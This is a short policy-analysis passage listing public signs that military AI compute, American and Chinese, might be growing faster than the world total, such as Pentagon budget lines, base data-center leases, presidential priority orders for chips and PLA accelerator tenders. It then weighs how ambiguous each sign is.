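Several public signs would suggest that military compute is growing faster than the world total:

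- The Pentagon moves its AI infrastructure request into the regular budget, and Congress funds it.
- The final lease at Fort Bliss or Dugway reserves a large part of the computing for the Army.
- Air Force units sign separate agreements to use the data centers on their bases.
- The president issues priority orders for AI chips or cloud capacity.
- The number of chips without a known owner grows faster than total sales.
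- PLA tenders start to ask for thousands of accelerators at a time, or stop naming accelerators at all.

Some of these signs are ambiguous. PLA tenders could stop naming accelerators because buyers had become more secretive or had started renting. A priority order would be much less ambiguous, and it could raise the share within weeks, whereas a new data center takes years.
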